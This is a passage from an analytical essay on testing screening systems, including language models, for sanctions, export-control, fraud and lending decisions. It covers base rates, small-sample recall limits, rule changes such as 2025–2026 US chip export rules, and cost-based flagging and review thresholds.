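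This is good evidence that language models distinguish similar organisation names much better than character matching does. Fuzzy methods gave high scores to similar names whether or not they referred to the same organisation, while the models usually scored true matches near 100 and the others near 0.

The 92% is a reduction in false alarms, so it doesn't depend on the test's half-and-half split. If live false alarms resemble those in the test, a bank whose fuzzy matching raises 10,000 per million payments could cut them to 800. With ten true matches in the million, precision would rise from 0.1% to a little over 1%. That would save a great deal of work, but nearly 99% of alerts would still be false.

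The detection gain is harder to apply to live screening, because half the matches in the test were identical copies that any method catches. If the language models caught all 1,378 matches, an 11% gain would mean that fuzzy matching caught about 1,241, made up of the 689 copies and 552 of the 689 variants. On the variants alone, the gain would be 25%. In live screening, the gain would depend on how many sanctioned parties appear under altered names.

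Allen and Hatfield compared one pair at a time, but a bank compares each customer with a whole list. The UK and EU lists that Huyut used have 7,103 entries for people. If a system wrongly matched 1 in 100,000 pairs, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 7% of innocent customers checked against every entry. Testing 1,378 non-matching pairs can't establish whether the rate is that low. Banks usually narrow the list to a few candidates first, which reduces the problem, but that step can miss people who are on the list.

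The study also left out individuals, whose names on the lists are often transliterated. All ten countries in the study use the Roman alphabet, although Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common original languages on the US lists. A language model wrote the close variants, so they may be easy for other language models. The study used a different model for this step to reduce that risk.

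Speed is another obstacle. The larger models took about three minutes for 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a cascade that sends only the uncertain pairs to a language model. It took 45% less time with almost no loss of accuracy, but they set its cut-offs using the same pairs they tested it on.

### Tests on newer models

Researchers have since tested newer models on people's names and on other scripts. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) released 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and other public registers. Analysts at OpenSanctions, which merges such lists into one database, had judged whether the two records in each pair described the same person, company or other entity.

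About 77% of the pairs are matches, whereas matches are the minority in live screening. A program that always answered "match" would have an F1 score of 0.87. A third of the pairs are matches that the database created automatically after an analyst merged two related records, which raises every method's score. GPT-4o had the highest F1 score, 0.99, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The existing rule-based matcher scored 0.91.

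Smith and colleagues publish each method's error counts as shares of the test, so anyone can recalculate the results for a different proportion of real matches. The table below shows them for an alert queue with two real matches per thousand alerts, the proportion that EU payment firms reported. It also shows two of Huyut's results, recalculated in the same way, for the language model gemma-4-31b and the date-of-birth rule.

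| Method | Test | Precision in the test | Alerts passed on per 1,000 | Precision in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | Smith and colleagues | 84% | 616 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Smith and colleagues | 99% | 41 | 5% |
| Date-of-birth rule | Huyut | 79% | 182 | 1% |
| gemma-4-31b | Huyut | 99% | 6 | 32% |

GPT-4o and gemma-4-31b had the same precision in their tests, to the nearest percentage point, but GPT-4o would pass on about seven times as many alerts. We can't tell from these results which model is better, because the tests contained different kinds of near-match. Huyut used invented customers and counted people rather than alerts. Smith and colleagues used only pairs that already shared a name or some other detail, but they compared lists with one another rather than with a bank's customers.

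The conversion also shows that a model can be useful even at low precision. With GPT-4o, analysts would read 41 alerts instead of 1,000, though the other 959 might include real matches. GPT-4o missed 0.9% of the matches in the test. If all those misses were among the pairs that analysts had judged themselves, the miss rate for such pairs would be 1.6%. The analysts' judgments are also past decisions, and Smith and colleagues note that some disagreements may reflect uncertain labels rather than model errors.

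OpenSanctions now uses language models to merge records in its own database. Its article *How LLMs are changing screening* describes a process in which one model proposes a decision, a second looks for reasons to distrust it, and disagreements go to a person. In one case, a similarity score of 0.97 suggested that two Austrian records described the same deputy councillor. The model flagged that one councillor sat in Schlins and the other in Schruns, which are different villages. The article gives no error rates, and it says most compliance teams are still deciding whether to use language models.

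### How many known violations a test needs

A bank can measure false alarms on as many legitimate payments as it likes, but it can measure recall only on the violations it knows about, which may be very few. In Abolfadl's test the best model caught 40 of 44 confirmed cases, or 91%, but with so few cases the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

A perfect score leaves uncertainty too. If a system misses a share m of all violations, the chance that it misses none in a random sample of n is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of m for which this chance is 5%:

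(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

A system that catches all 30 known violations in a test could still be missing 10% of violations in general. To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%, it has to catch 300 out of 300. If it misses one, the test needs about 475 violations to support the same claim, and if it misses two, about 630.

Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. A screening test, like a drug trial, can miss a rare harm because it is too small.

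At ten matches per million, a bank would have to screen 30 million payments to encounter 300 matches, and it would have to recognise them all. But it knows mainly about the ones its existing system caught. The rule of three assumes a random sample of all violations, so a perfect score on 300 previously detected cases supports a claim only about the kinds of violation the bank already detects.

### Routine cases and hard cases

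A model's overall accuracy can be high because most cases are easy. Suppose a licensing office receives 10,000 applications, of which 9,500 are repeat orders from established buyers and 500 come from new buyers. A model that decides 99.9% of the repeat orders correctly but only 80% of the applications from new buyers is 98.9% accurate overall. It makes about 10 errors on the repeat orders and 100 on the applications from new buyers, which are 5% of the total but account for about 90% of the errors.

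If violations are concentrated among the new buyers, those 100 errors matter most. The office also needs the least help with repeat orders, which is the reason IAPS gave for testing classification models on edge cases. A test without the repeat orders would show 80% accuracy, a measure closer to what the model would contribute.

Huyut's results for name-matching software show the same effect on recall. The software raised an alert for every listed person whose customer record had the exact listed name, a known alias or a changed word order. It caught 99% of names with typing errors, 90.5% of Cyrillic names in Turkish spelling and 69% of Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling. Each of the six groups had 200 people, so the average was 93.1%. If a bank's test file contained 98% exact names and 2% Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling, the average would be 99.4%, but the software would still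 miss 31% of the Arabic-origin names.

The language models that reviewed the alerts also had weaknesses. Deepseek-v4.1-flash missed 1 of 558 listed people whose recorded date of birth matched the list. It missed 20 of 559 whose dates Huyut had changed slightly, for example by swapping the day and month, even though its instructions included the bank's policy of disregarding such differences. A test with only matching dates would have shown almost perfect recall.

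Live violations may include more hard cases than a test file does. A sanctioned company has reason to move money under a name that isn't listed, and a buyer who expects a refusal may set up a new firm. Sanctioned parties have more reason to change their details as banks get better at catching exact matches.

Testers can address this by reporting recall separately for each type of case, but they then need enough violations of each type. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule of three to subgroups of patients, and the same arithmetic works here. Suppose a system catches all 300 violations in a test, 240 with exact names and 60 with transliterated ones. The upper limit on its miss rate is 1% overall but 5% for transliterated names. Getting the limit for transliterated names down to 1% would take 300 of them, all caught.

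Testers can generate that many from the sanctions lists, as Huyut did. But they learn less from ten spellings of one person's name than from the names of ten different people, because a system that misses one spelling will often miss the others.

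## What happens when the rules change

Past cases are a reliable guide to future ones only if the two are alike and the same answers are still correct for them. In screening, this condition can fail in three ways, and a correction that works for one may be useless for another.

### Three kinds of change

The mix of applicants may change. A lender that starts advertising to self-employed people will receive more applications from people with irregular incomes, even if such people repay as often as they always did.

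The base rate may change while each kind of case looks the same as before. After criminals steal a retailer's card records, fraud might rise from 1 in 10,000 payments to 1 in 2,000, even though the frauds follow familiar patterns and honest customers shop as usual.

The correct answer may also change for an identical file. On 18 November 2026, an American exporter could generally send advanced chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre without a licence, but the next day the same shipment needed one.

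If X is the file and Y is the correct answer, the lender's new advertising changes P(X) (covariate shift), the theft of card records changes P(Y) (label shift), and the export rule changes P(Y | X), the answer for a given file (concept drift). A lender can often correct for new applicants by reweighting old cases, and a bank can use Bayes' rule to recalculate precision at a new base rate. Neither method helps when the correct answer for a given file changes, because the old decisions on the affected cases are now wrong and reweighting doesn't correct them.

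A new rule can also change who applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on AI chips for China, predicted about 100 more licence applications a year. Exporters are more likely to apply if the Bureau reviews applications case by case than if it presumes it will deny them.

### US export rules since September 2025

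| Date | Change | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Affiliates Rule covers affiliates of certain listed companies | No licence needed under this rule | Licence needed |
| 10 November 2025 | Bureau suspends the Affiliates Rule | Licence needed | No licence needed under this rule |
| 15 January 2026 | New policy on H200-class chips going from the US to China and Macau | Presumed denial | Case-by-case review |
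| 19 November 2026 | New controls on advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | No licence needed for most buyers | Licence needed, except for qualifying US-headquartered companies |

An exporter shipping to a listed company's subsidiary might have needed a licence in October 2025, while the Affiliates Rule was in force, but not in August or December. If a model were trained on that year's records without their dates, its training data would contain identical files with opposite answers. It would learn the more common answer, and October's decisions would look like errors. The rule's suspension was due to end in November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs it until 10 January 2027. If the suspension ends then, October's answers will be correct again.

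The January 2026 rule covers chips, such as Nvidia's H200, with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and total processing performance (TPP), the regulators' measure of computing power, below 21,000. To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify, among other things, that shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of those to US customers, and that an independent US laboratory will check every shipment. It also has to list remote users in China, Russia and six other places. Exporters had no reason to provide these facts before 2026, so nobody can tell from an old refusal whether the Bureau would approve the same application today.

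The Bureau still applies the old presumption of denial to chips shipped from outside the United States. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that chips made abroad must first enter the country, at a 25% duty, to qualify for the new review. Two applications for the same chip and the same buyer can therefore need different answers depending on where the shipment begins.

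Testers could wait for new decisions, but the first ones may be poor labels. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes House committee records of approvals from December 2025 to May 2026. The records begin the month before the rule took effect, so practice may have changed before the written policy did. The number of chips also doesn't show the number of decisions, because one licence can cover many chips.

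Some of those decisions are in dispute. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees the Bureau, pressed staff to speed up approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. If so, a model that matched every approval would partly be matching one official's priorities.

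There are also few outcomes to check the approvals against, because officials can't inspect how a buyer uses chips that never arrive. The House records carry the status "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia stopped selling there altogether in November, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

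The November rule leaves even less to test on, because most buyers in the five countries needed no licence before and the Bureau has no past decisions about them. Companies with headquarters or parents in China or other arms-embargoed countries already needed a licence wherever they operated. Any earlier decisions for Malaysia or Brazil would therefore mainly concern such companies, and would be a poor guide to how the Bureau should treat a Malaysian or Brazilian company.

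Part of the rule depends on events after the export, which no model could find in the original file. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China and the other restricted countries. About 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling would reach that total. If a data centre takes on such customers later, whoever makes the transfer needs a licence then, even if the original export was lawful.

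### A rule that reverses 6% of the answers

Suppose a model makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and is 97% accurate on every type of case. A new rule then reverses the correct answer for 600 of these decisions (6%), but the model keeps giving the same answers.

| Cases | Number | Model right under the old rule | Model right under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 9,400 | 9,118 (97%) | 9,118 (97%) |
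| Affected | 600 | 582 (97%) | 18 (3%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,700 (97%) | 9,136 (91.4%) |

In the affected group, the model's 582 correct answers are now wrong, and its 18 mistakes have become correct. If a is the old accuracy and q is the share of cases whose answer reverses, the new accuracy is:

a − q(2a − 1)

A more accurate model does worse on the affected cases. A perfect one would get all 600 wrong.

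A change like the January rule's is milder, because case-by-case review doesn't turn every refusal into an approval. Suppose all 600 affected applications used to deserve refusal, and 240 of them now deserve approval for reasons the model can't detect. The model still refuses 97% of the 600, so it is right in only about 59% of the affected cases. Its overall accuracy is 94.7%, which might not worry a manager.

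A random hold-out test can't detect any of this if the records end before the rule changes. The held-out cases are labelled under the old rule, so the model scores 97% on them both the day before the change and the day after.

Including some newer cases may not be enough to correct the model. Suppose the records cover ten months under the old rule and two under the new one, with the same number of cases each month. A model that doesn't use the date will learn the old answer for affected cases, because five-sixths of its examples have it. It will score about 96% on a random hold-out, the average of ten months at 97% and two at 91.4%, but its accuracy on the next month's cases will be 91.4%.

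### What a test on later cases adds

An out-of-time test uses only cases later than any used to build the model. If testers build the model on the ten months before the rule change and test it on the two months after, its accuracy is 91.4%. If they also score the affected cases separately, they find that accuracy on those cases is 3%, which shows them where the problem is.

Banks have another reason to separate the training and test periods. The same customer may appear in the records every month, so a random split can put that customer's March record in the training data and their April record in the test data. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of retail banking customers, therefore leaves a three-month gap between the training period and the later data.

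How much a random split overstates a model's performance depends on the dates. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) measured the difference for three models that predict whether people will click on online advertisements. In one comparison, the random split gave an AUC about 0.014 higher than the test on the nearest later day. Its calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was only 55% to 74% of the later day's. When the researchers repeated the comparison from a second starting date, the AUC scores differed by less than 0.001. A bank that ran only the second comparison would have concluded that time made little difference. These figures come from advertising clicks, not loans or payments, so they don't estimate the gap in screening.

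In credit, *CredWise* (2026) reports that 19.7% of LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2016 defaulted, compared with 23.1% of loans from 2017 and 15.8% from 2018. A lender that forecast 2017 from the earlier average would have underestimated defaults by about 5,800 among that year's 169,300 loans. An unchanged program that predicted repayment for every loan would have been 80.3% accurate in the first period, 76.9% in 2017 and 84.2% in 2018.

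The figure for 2018 may be too low. The data contain only 56,311 loans from that year, a third of the 2017 number, probably because many of the newer loans hadn't finished. Lenders who want recent test cases often have this problem, because they know least about the outcomes of their most recent loans.

An out-of-time test detects only changes that have already happened. A test on cases from summer 2026 would have given no warning of November's rule. A model that applied the Affiliates Rule would have had an advantage in a test on cases from October 2025, just before the Bureau suspended the rule.

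A rule change that affects few cases can also go unnoticed in the overall score. If it reverses 0.6% of answers instead of 6%, accuracy falls from 97% to 96.4%. Among 500 later cases, only about three would be affected, and chance alone can easily move the score by more than 0.6 percentage points.

The labels may be out of date too. If licensing officers keep applying the old rule out of habit, an old model will keep agreeing with them, and even a test on last week's decisions will show 97% accuracy. An out-of-time test also has every gap described earlier, such as refused loans and discounted alerts with no known outcome.

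### People who adapt to the screening

Some changes happen because the screening works. Suppose 80 of every 100 frauds at a bank use stolen cards for large purchases, and the other 20 use newly opened accounts. The bank's model catches 95% of the first kind and 40% of the second, for an overall recall of 84%. Half of the people using stolen cards then switch to new accounts because the bank blocks so many of their payments. The model still catches the same share of each kind, but its overall recall falls to 62%.

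This is a change in the mix of cases, and the bank could correct for it if it knew the new mix. But its records mostly contain fraud that it caught or customers reported. If new-account fraud is harder to detect, the records will understate how many fraudsters have switched to it, and recall measured on them will be higher than the true recall.

Export controls face the same pressure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. A model trained to recognise suspicious shipments to China would have been unlikely to flag a shipment to a data centre in Malaysia, since the chips really were going there. The rule is evidence that officials consider this evasion serious, but the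 Bureau doesn't say how much computing power companies obtained this way, so we can't tell how common it is.

### Models that change the data they learn from

Honest applicants respond to screening as well. A borrower who gets a loan and repays it ends up with a better credit record, while someone the lender refuses may not. Researchers call a model's effect on the population it predicts performative, and Perdomo and colleagues developed the mathematics. They proved that a lender that repeatedly retrains on current data can reach a stable model, one that is the best choice for the population that the model itself produces. The condition is:

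εβ / γ < 1

Here ε measures how strongly the population reacts to a change in the model, β how sensitive the training calculation is to changes in the data, and γ how sharply the training loss rises as the model moves away from the best one. If the reaction is weak enough, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable one.

That proof assumes the lender observes every outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows what can go wrong if the lender learns only from the people it accepts. In the paper's simplest example, nine-tenths of applicants are one type and one-tenth are another, and all would repay. Raising the model's single setting increases the predicted chance of repayment for the small group and lowers it for the large one.

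If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best setting would be zero, which accepts all applicants. But if the setting starts even slightly above zero, the lender accepts only the small group. They all repay, so retraining pushes the setting to its maximum, and the lender keeps refusing the other nine-tenths. The model's predictions match every outcome the lender observes, so its accuracy appears to be 100% when it is actually 10%. Nobody in the example changes their behaviour, so the missing outcomes alone are enough to cause the failure.

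Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious form of retraining. For each refused applicant, the lender sets a lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment and trains the model against roughly the worst case in that range. It can narrow the range by assuming that people with similar files repay at similar rates, and by using data on everyone it has ever accepted.

They tested this in a simulated credit market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, where a model's predictions raised or lowered people's credit scores. Of the methods tested, the cautious one ended closest to the model a lender with complete information would reach. A doubly robust estimator diverged, perhaps because a strict acceptance threshold leaves some applicants with no chance of a loan. Adding data from earlier versions of the model made almost no difference to ordinary retraining.

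The method requires a lender to know how quickly repayment rates can change between similar files, which it can't learn from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, the researchers estimated this from a small group accepted at random. The main simulation keeps the chance of repayment fixed for any given credit score, so it doesn't represent fraudsters who learn to imitate a good file. A stable model can also be far from the best one available.

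### Can a language model read the new rule instead?

A scorecard needs new decisions before it can learn a new rule, but a language model can use the text of a rule on the day it appears. If the model applies the text correctly, the lack of past decisions doesn't affect its performance. This is a serious objection to the argument that rule changes make past accuracy a poor guide to reliability, and the evidence on it is mixed.

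*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening* (Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct export control study. The team collected 50 descriptions of UK research projects, and a compliance officer at the University of Liverpool judged whether each was subject to export control. The team then put the same question to GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3, first without the UK's control list and then with the list supplied, and analysed more than 1,400 outputs.

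| Instructions | GPT-4o accuracy | LLaMA-3.3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 70.2% |
| Question and control list | 73.0% | 71.6% |
| Step-by-step questions based on the officer's procedure | 86.0% | 83.7% |

The control list barely helped. The percentages are consistent with 215 answers per model (43 scored projects, with five wordings of the question), which would mean GPT-4o got 158 right without the list and 157 with it. The step-by-step questions, such as whether anything would leave the UK and whether an exemption for basic research applied, helped much more.

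The 1,400 outputs are repeated answers about the same few projects, so they provide less evidence than 1,400 separate cases would. The officer also reviewed the models' answers to refine the instructions, apparently on the same projects, so the final scores may be too high. Answering "not controlled" every time would have matched about 63% of the officer's judgments.

Alotaibi and colleagues also asked the models to reconsider only the answers already known to be wrong, and GPT-4o corrected 4 of 11. In live screening nobody knows which answers are wrong, and a model asked to reconsider all of them might also abandon some correct ones.

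In another test, both models changed their answer from "no" to "yes" when the researchers added a Saudi university to a project's partners, but not when they added a Dutch one. Destination can legitimately matter in export control, but the officer's own questions give no reason to treat these two partners differently. The researchers consider the change bias, though one pair of examples can't show how often it happens.

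Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The study tested whether the models could apply a written rule, but the control list stayed the same throughout, so the study did not show whether they could switch to a new one. Newer models have had little published testing on export control beyond small trials such as IAPS's informal test of classification.

Legal researchers have tested changes in the law more directly. *LawShift* (Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 types of change to statutes, according to *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *TW-LegalBench* (2026) summarises the results as showing that the leading models of the time fell back on outdated legal concepts from their training data. *CALRK-Bench* (2026) likewise reports that the models often failed to adjust their judgments.

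*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a later test of three AI systems on 60 contract law cases. The systems scored 80% to 100% on settled topics such as offer and acceptance. On ten cases about a 2018 amendment and related developments, ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 scored 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%, though ten cases are too few to rank the systems. The amendment was years old, so the training data probably included it, but probably also included many more judgments from before it.

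If a model is given the text of the rules, someone has to make sure that text is current. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 questions about EU laws that repeal, extend or correct one another. They gave models the relevant documents, but altered details such as the date a law took effect. The models were told they could disregard misleading material, but they often relied on it, and larger models were more prone to do so. The systems tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B, are well behind today's best, so the size of the problem may have changed. A screening system that retrieves last year's regulation could still lead to this error.

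Even a model that reads the regulations perfectly can give the wrong answer if officials don't enforce them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set worldwide licence requirements for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, but ArentFox Schiff noted after the January 2026 change that the requirements still appeared in the regulations. The Bureau formally removed them only in November 2026. For about 18 months, a model that used the published text without the Bureau's announcements would have applied licence requirements that nobody enforced.

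Some rules also don't determine the outcome. "Case-by-case review" may specify which facts to consider, but not how officials will weigh them. Reading the rules and facts may also be the easier part of the job. Yang and colleagues tested models on 2,521 tasks from Chinese environmental enforcement. The models did well where the facts and rules were explicit, but were unreliable at detecting contradictions and combining evidence from several sources, which is how an investigator might expose a front company.

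Language models therefore have an advantage when a new rule is explicit and the file contains the facts it requires. But accuracy on past decisions can't measure that advantage, because following the new rule counts as an error wherever the old decision was different. In the example of 10,000 cases, a language model that applied the new rule perfectly would match 94% of the old decisions, while the outdated model would match 97%.

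Many past decisions can go out of date. *NitiBench+* (2026) compared the laws cited in Thai court decisions with the laws in force on 1 September 2026, and found that most of the decisions cited at least one provision that had since changed or disappeared. Testers could discard those decisions, but they would be left with only the cases that the changes didn't affect. To find out whether a model can apply a new rule, they need cases with answers that follow that rule, such as test cases written from its text.

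## Unequal costs of errors and the limits of human review

Accuracy gives a missed violation and a false alarm equal weight, so a more accurate system can do more harm than a less accurate one. Suppose a bank screens 100,000 payments, of which 200 are violations. A missed violation costs 100 units and a false alarm costs 1, mainly for the analyst's time.

| System | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
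|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 400 | 99.5% | 10,400 |
| B | 20 | 1,980 | 98.0% | 3,980 |
| Program that clears everything | 200 | 0 | 99.8% | 20,000 |

The most accurate option is the most expensive, and the least accurate is the cheapest.

The bank can choose between A and B without knowing the exact costs of errors. System B has 80 fewer misses than A but 1,580 more false alarms, so it is cheaper if a miss costs more than about 20 times as much as a false alarm. Managers who disagree about whether the ratio is 100 or 1,000 may still agree that it is above 20.

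### When to flag a case

The same reasoning gives a rule for single cases. Let p be the probability that a payment is a violation, c_miss the cost of a miss and c_FA the cost of a false alarm. Clearing the payment has an expected cost of p × c_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FA. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the bank should flag a payment when the probability that it is illicit exceeds 50%, a threshold that also maximises accuracy. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 1%, and at 1,000 times to about 0.1%. At these lower thresholds, the bank should flag even payments that are almost certainly innocent.

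The rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. Among payments that it scores at 0.1%, about one in 1,000 should be a violation. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer halved every probability, AUC would stay the same, but every payment originally scored between 0.1% and 0.2% would drop below the threshold.

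Calibration is hardest to check at low probabilities. To measure a true rate to within a fifth of its value with 95% confidence, a bank needs to investigate about 380 cases if the rate is 20%, and about 96,000 if it is 0.1%. The bank's records are unlikely to contain that many investigated cases, because it usually clears payments with such low scores without investigating them.

An error in this range can be expensive. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 payments a 0.05% chance of being a violation, but 0.3% of them are violations. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the bank clears them all based on the scores and misses 30 violations, which costs as much as 30,000 false alarms. Flagging every payment would have produced just under 10,000 false alarms.

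Developers can also cause poor calibration by adding violations to the training data. If half the training cases are violations but only one live payment in 1,000 is, a score of 50% corresponds to a real probability of 0.1%. A bank that applied the 0.1% threshold to the raw scores would flag far too many payments.

### What the errors cost in practice

Some missed violations can lead to official penalties. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) page *Penalties*, an exporter faces a fine of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can also bar a company from exporting. For breaches of the main US sanctions statute, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists a fixed-dollar maximum of $377,700. Both maximums still apply because the government cancelled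 the usual annual increase, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*.

One screening error can lead to many violations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter penalized for shipments to restricted Chinese entity* describes a company that sent 74 shipments to a listed Chinese firm. One of the exporter's customers had chosen the firm as a contractor, and a data entry error kept the exporter's screening system from checking it. The article gives a maximum fine of $364,992 per violation, so the error exposed the exporter to fines of at least $27 million.

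A company pays a fine only if the authorities discover the violation. Suppose reviewing an alert costs $100 and the fine for a missed violation is $374,474. If the authorities discover every violation, review is worth its cost to the company when the probability of a violation is above about 0.03%. If they discover only one in 20, the expected fine falls to about $18,700 and this threshold rises to about 0.5%. A company that considered only its own costs would clear many shipments that the government would want it to flag.

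Fines are also a poor measure of harm. BIS (2026) announced a $252 million penalty for Applied Materials, which had shipped about $126 million of chipmaking equipment to a listed Chinese company without a licence. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a suspended penalty of $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the goods, for selling about $400,000 of brushes to two listed companies. The second ratio could be higher because the brush sales involved 18 violations, each with its own maximum.

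Some people resist putting a price on such misses. BIS settled with the chip-design software company Cadence, which admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly passed US technology to organisations supporting China's nuclear weapons programme. The case illustrates the kind of harm export screening is meant to prevent, although it wasn't a screening error. That harm has no market price, and the exporter doesn't bear most of it.

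An institution that won't say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm still implies an answer when it sets a threshold. Flagging cases above a probability of t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, so a bank that flags payments above a 2% probability has in effect chosen a ratio of 49. If a miss were infinitely bad, the threshold would be zero and the bank would have to flag every payment.

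The harm from false alarms is seldom officially estimated. EU payment firms have reported that as many as 99.8% of flagged payments were false alarms. At that rate, a firm that rejected every flagged payment would turn away about 500 legitimate payments for every real match. That makes sense only if missing a real match does at least 500 times as much harm as rejecting a legitimate payment. Customers bear much of the harm from wrongful rejections, and a firm may leave it out of its calculation.

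Even a delay can be costly for exporters. Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million BIS penalty* reports BIS's allegation that people at the company discussed the risk of losing a Chinese customer's business while they waited for licensing decisions.

The costs of errors are easier to estimate in payment fraud because the merchant bears much of the cost of both kinds. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) estimates them for a large online merchant. An approved fraud costs the merchant three times the value of the purchase, because it loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. A wrongly blocked purchase costs 0.8 times its value, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future business, which is worth three times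 the purchase.

With these figures, the merchant should block a purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds 0.8 / 3.8, or 21%. The calculation leaves out the inconvenience to honest customers, so a regulator might prefer a higher threshold.

A lender can make a similar calculation. Suppose it earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $500 on each default. It should refuse applicants whose risk of default exceeds 100 / 600, or 16.7%. But an applicant who needs the money to start a business or repair a car may lose much more than $100 from a wrongful refusal, and the lender's formula doesn't include that loss.

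### Past decisions reflect past priorities

A person who refuses an application has judged both how risky it is and how much risk is acceptable. The record usually contains only the refusal, so a model trained on it learns both judgments together. If the model gives an application a 30% chance of refusal, reviewers refused about 30% of similar ones. That figure isn't the probability of a violation, so it shouldn't be compared with the cost threshold.

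The acceptable risk can change even if the applicants don't. If a government caps interest rates and the lender now earns $60 on each repaid loan instead of $100, its threshold falls from 16.7% to 10.7%. Its past approvals of people between those two levels no longer reflect what it wants, even if it estimated their risk correctly.

*The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026) studies a small-business lender where people made every decision from 2016 to 2020 and an AI system made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Loan officers then took over again, with AI recommendations. The lender wanted to reach more clients and respond to a government cap on interest. Pooling its records from all three periods would mix decisions made by different methods and with different aims.

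Export licensing may be going through a similar change. IAPS cites Kessler's July 2026 testimony that BIS was applying more scrutiny to licences. In an April survey, exporters had reported longer delays. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* that fines for exporters are rising and that pending legislation could increase them further. An exporter that trained a model on its own decisions from a more lenient period would accept risks that now cost more.

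Reviewers may also apply different standards to different people. In *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, Jung (2025) showed 720 Egyptian loan officers past applications with randomly assigned names. They approved the same application 6.2% more often if it had a man's name. The gap was concentrated among low-quality loans, such as those that later defaulted, so the officers were more willing to risk a default when they thought the applicant was a man. A model trained on such decisions could learn this double standard even if nobody at the bank had approved it as policy.

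### Referring cases to a person

Many organisations don't let a model make every decision. The merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied automatically approved purchases that scored below 500 on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and declined those that scored above 617. Analysts reviewed most of the purchases in between and could pass difficult ones to a senior colleague.

Costs determine how wide that middle range should be. Suppose releasing a violation costs 100, blocking a legitimate payment costs 10 and a review costs 1. If reviewers are always right, the bank should refer payments with a probability of violation between 1% and 90%. It is cheaper to clear payments below that range and block those above it without reviewing either.

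If reviewers recognise only 70% of the violations they see but never block a legitimate payment, the range in which the bank should refer payments shrinks to between 1.4% and 22.5%. A payment with a 50% chance of being a violation was previously a clear case for referral, but the bank should now block it outright because a reviewer might release it even if it is a violation.

Reviewers do make such mistakes. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), people acting as investment advisers endorsed fraudulent investments 13% to 14% of the time, while AI models almost never did. These rates are for investment advice, so they don't transfer directly to sanctions alerts or licence applications.

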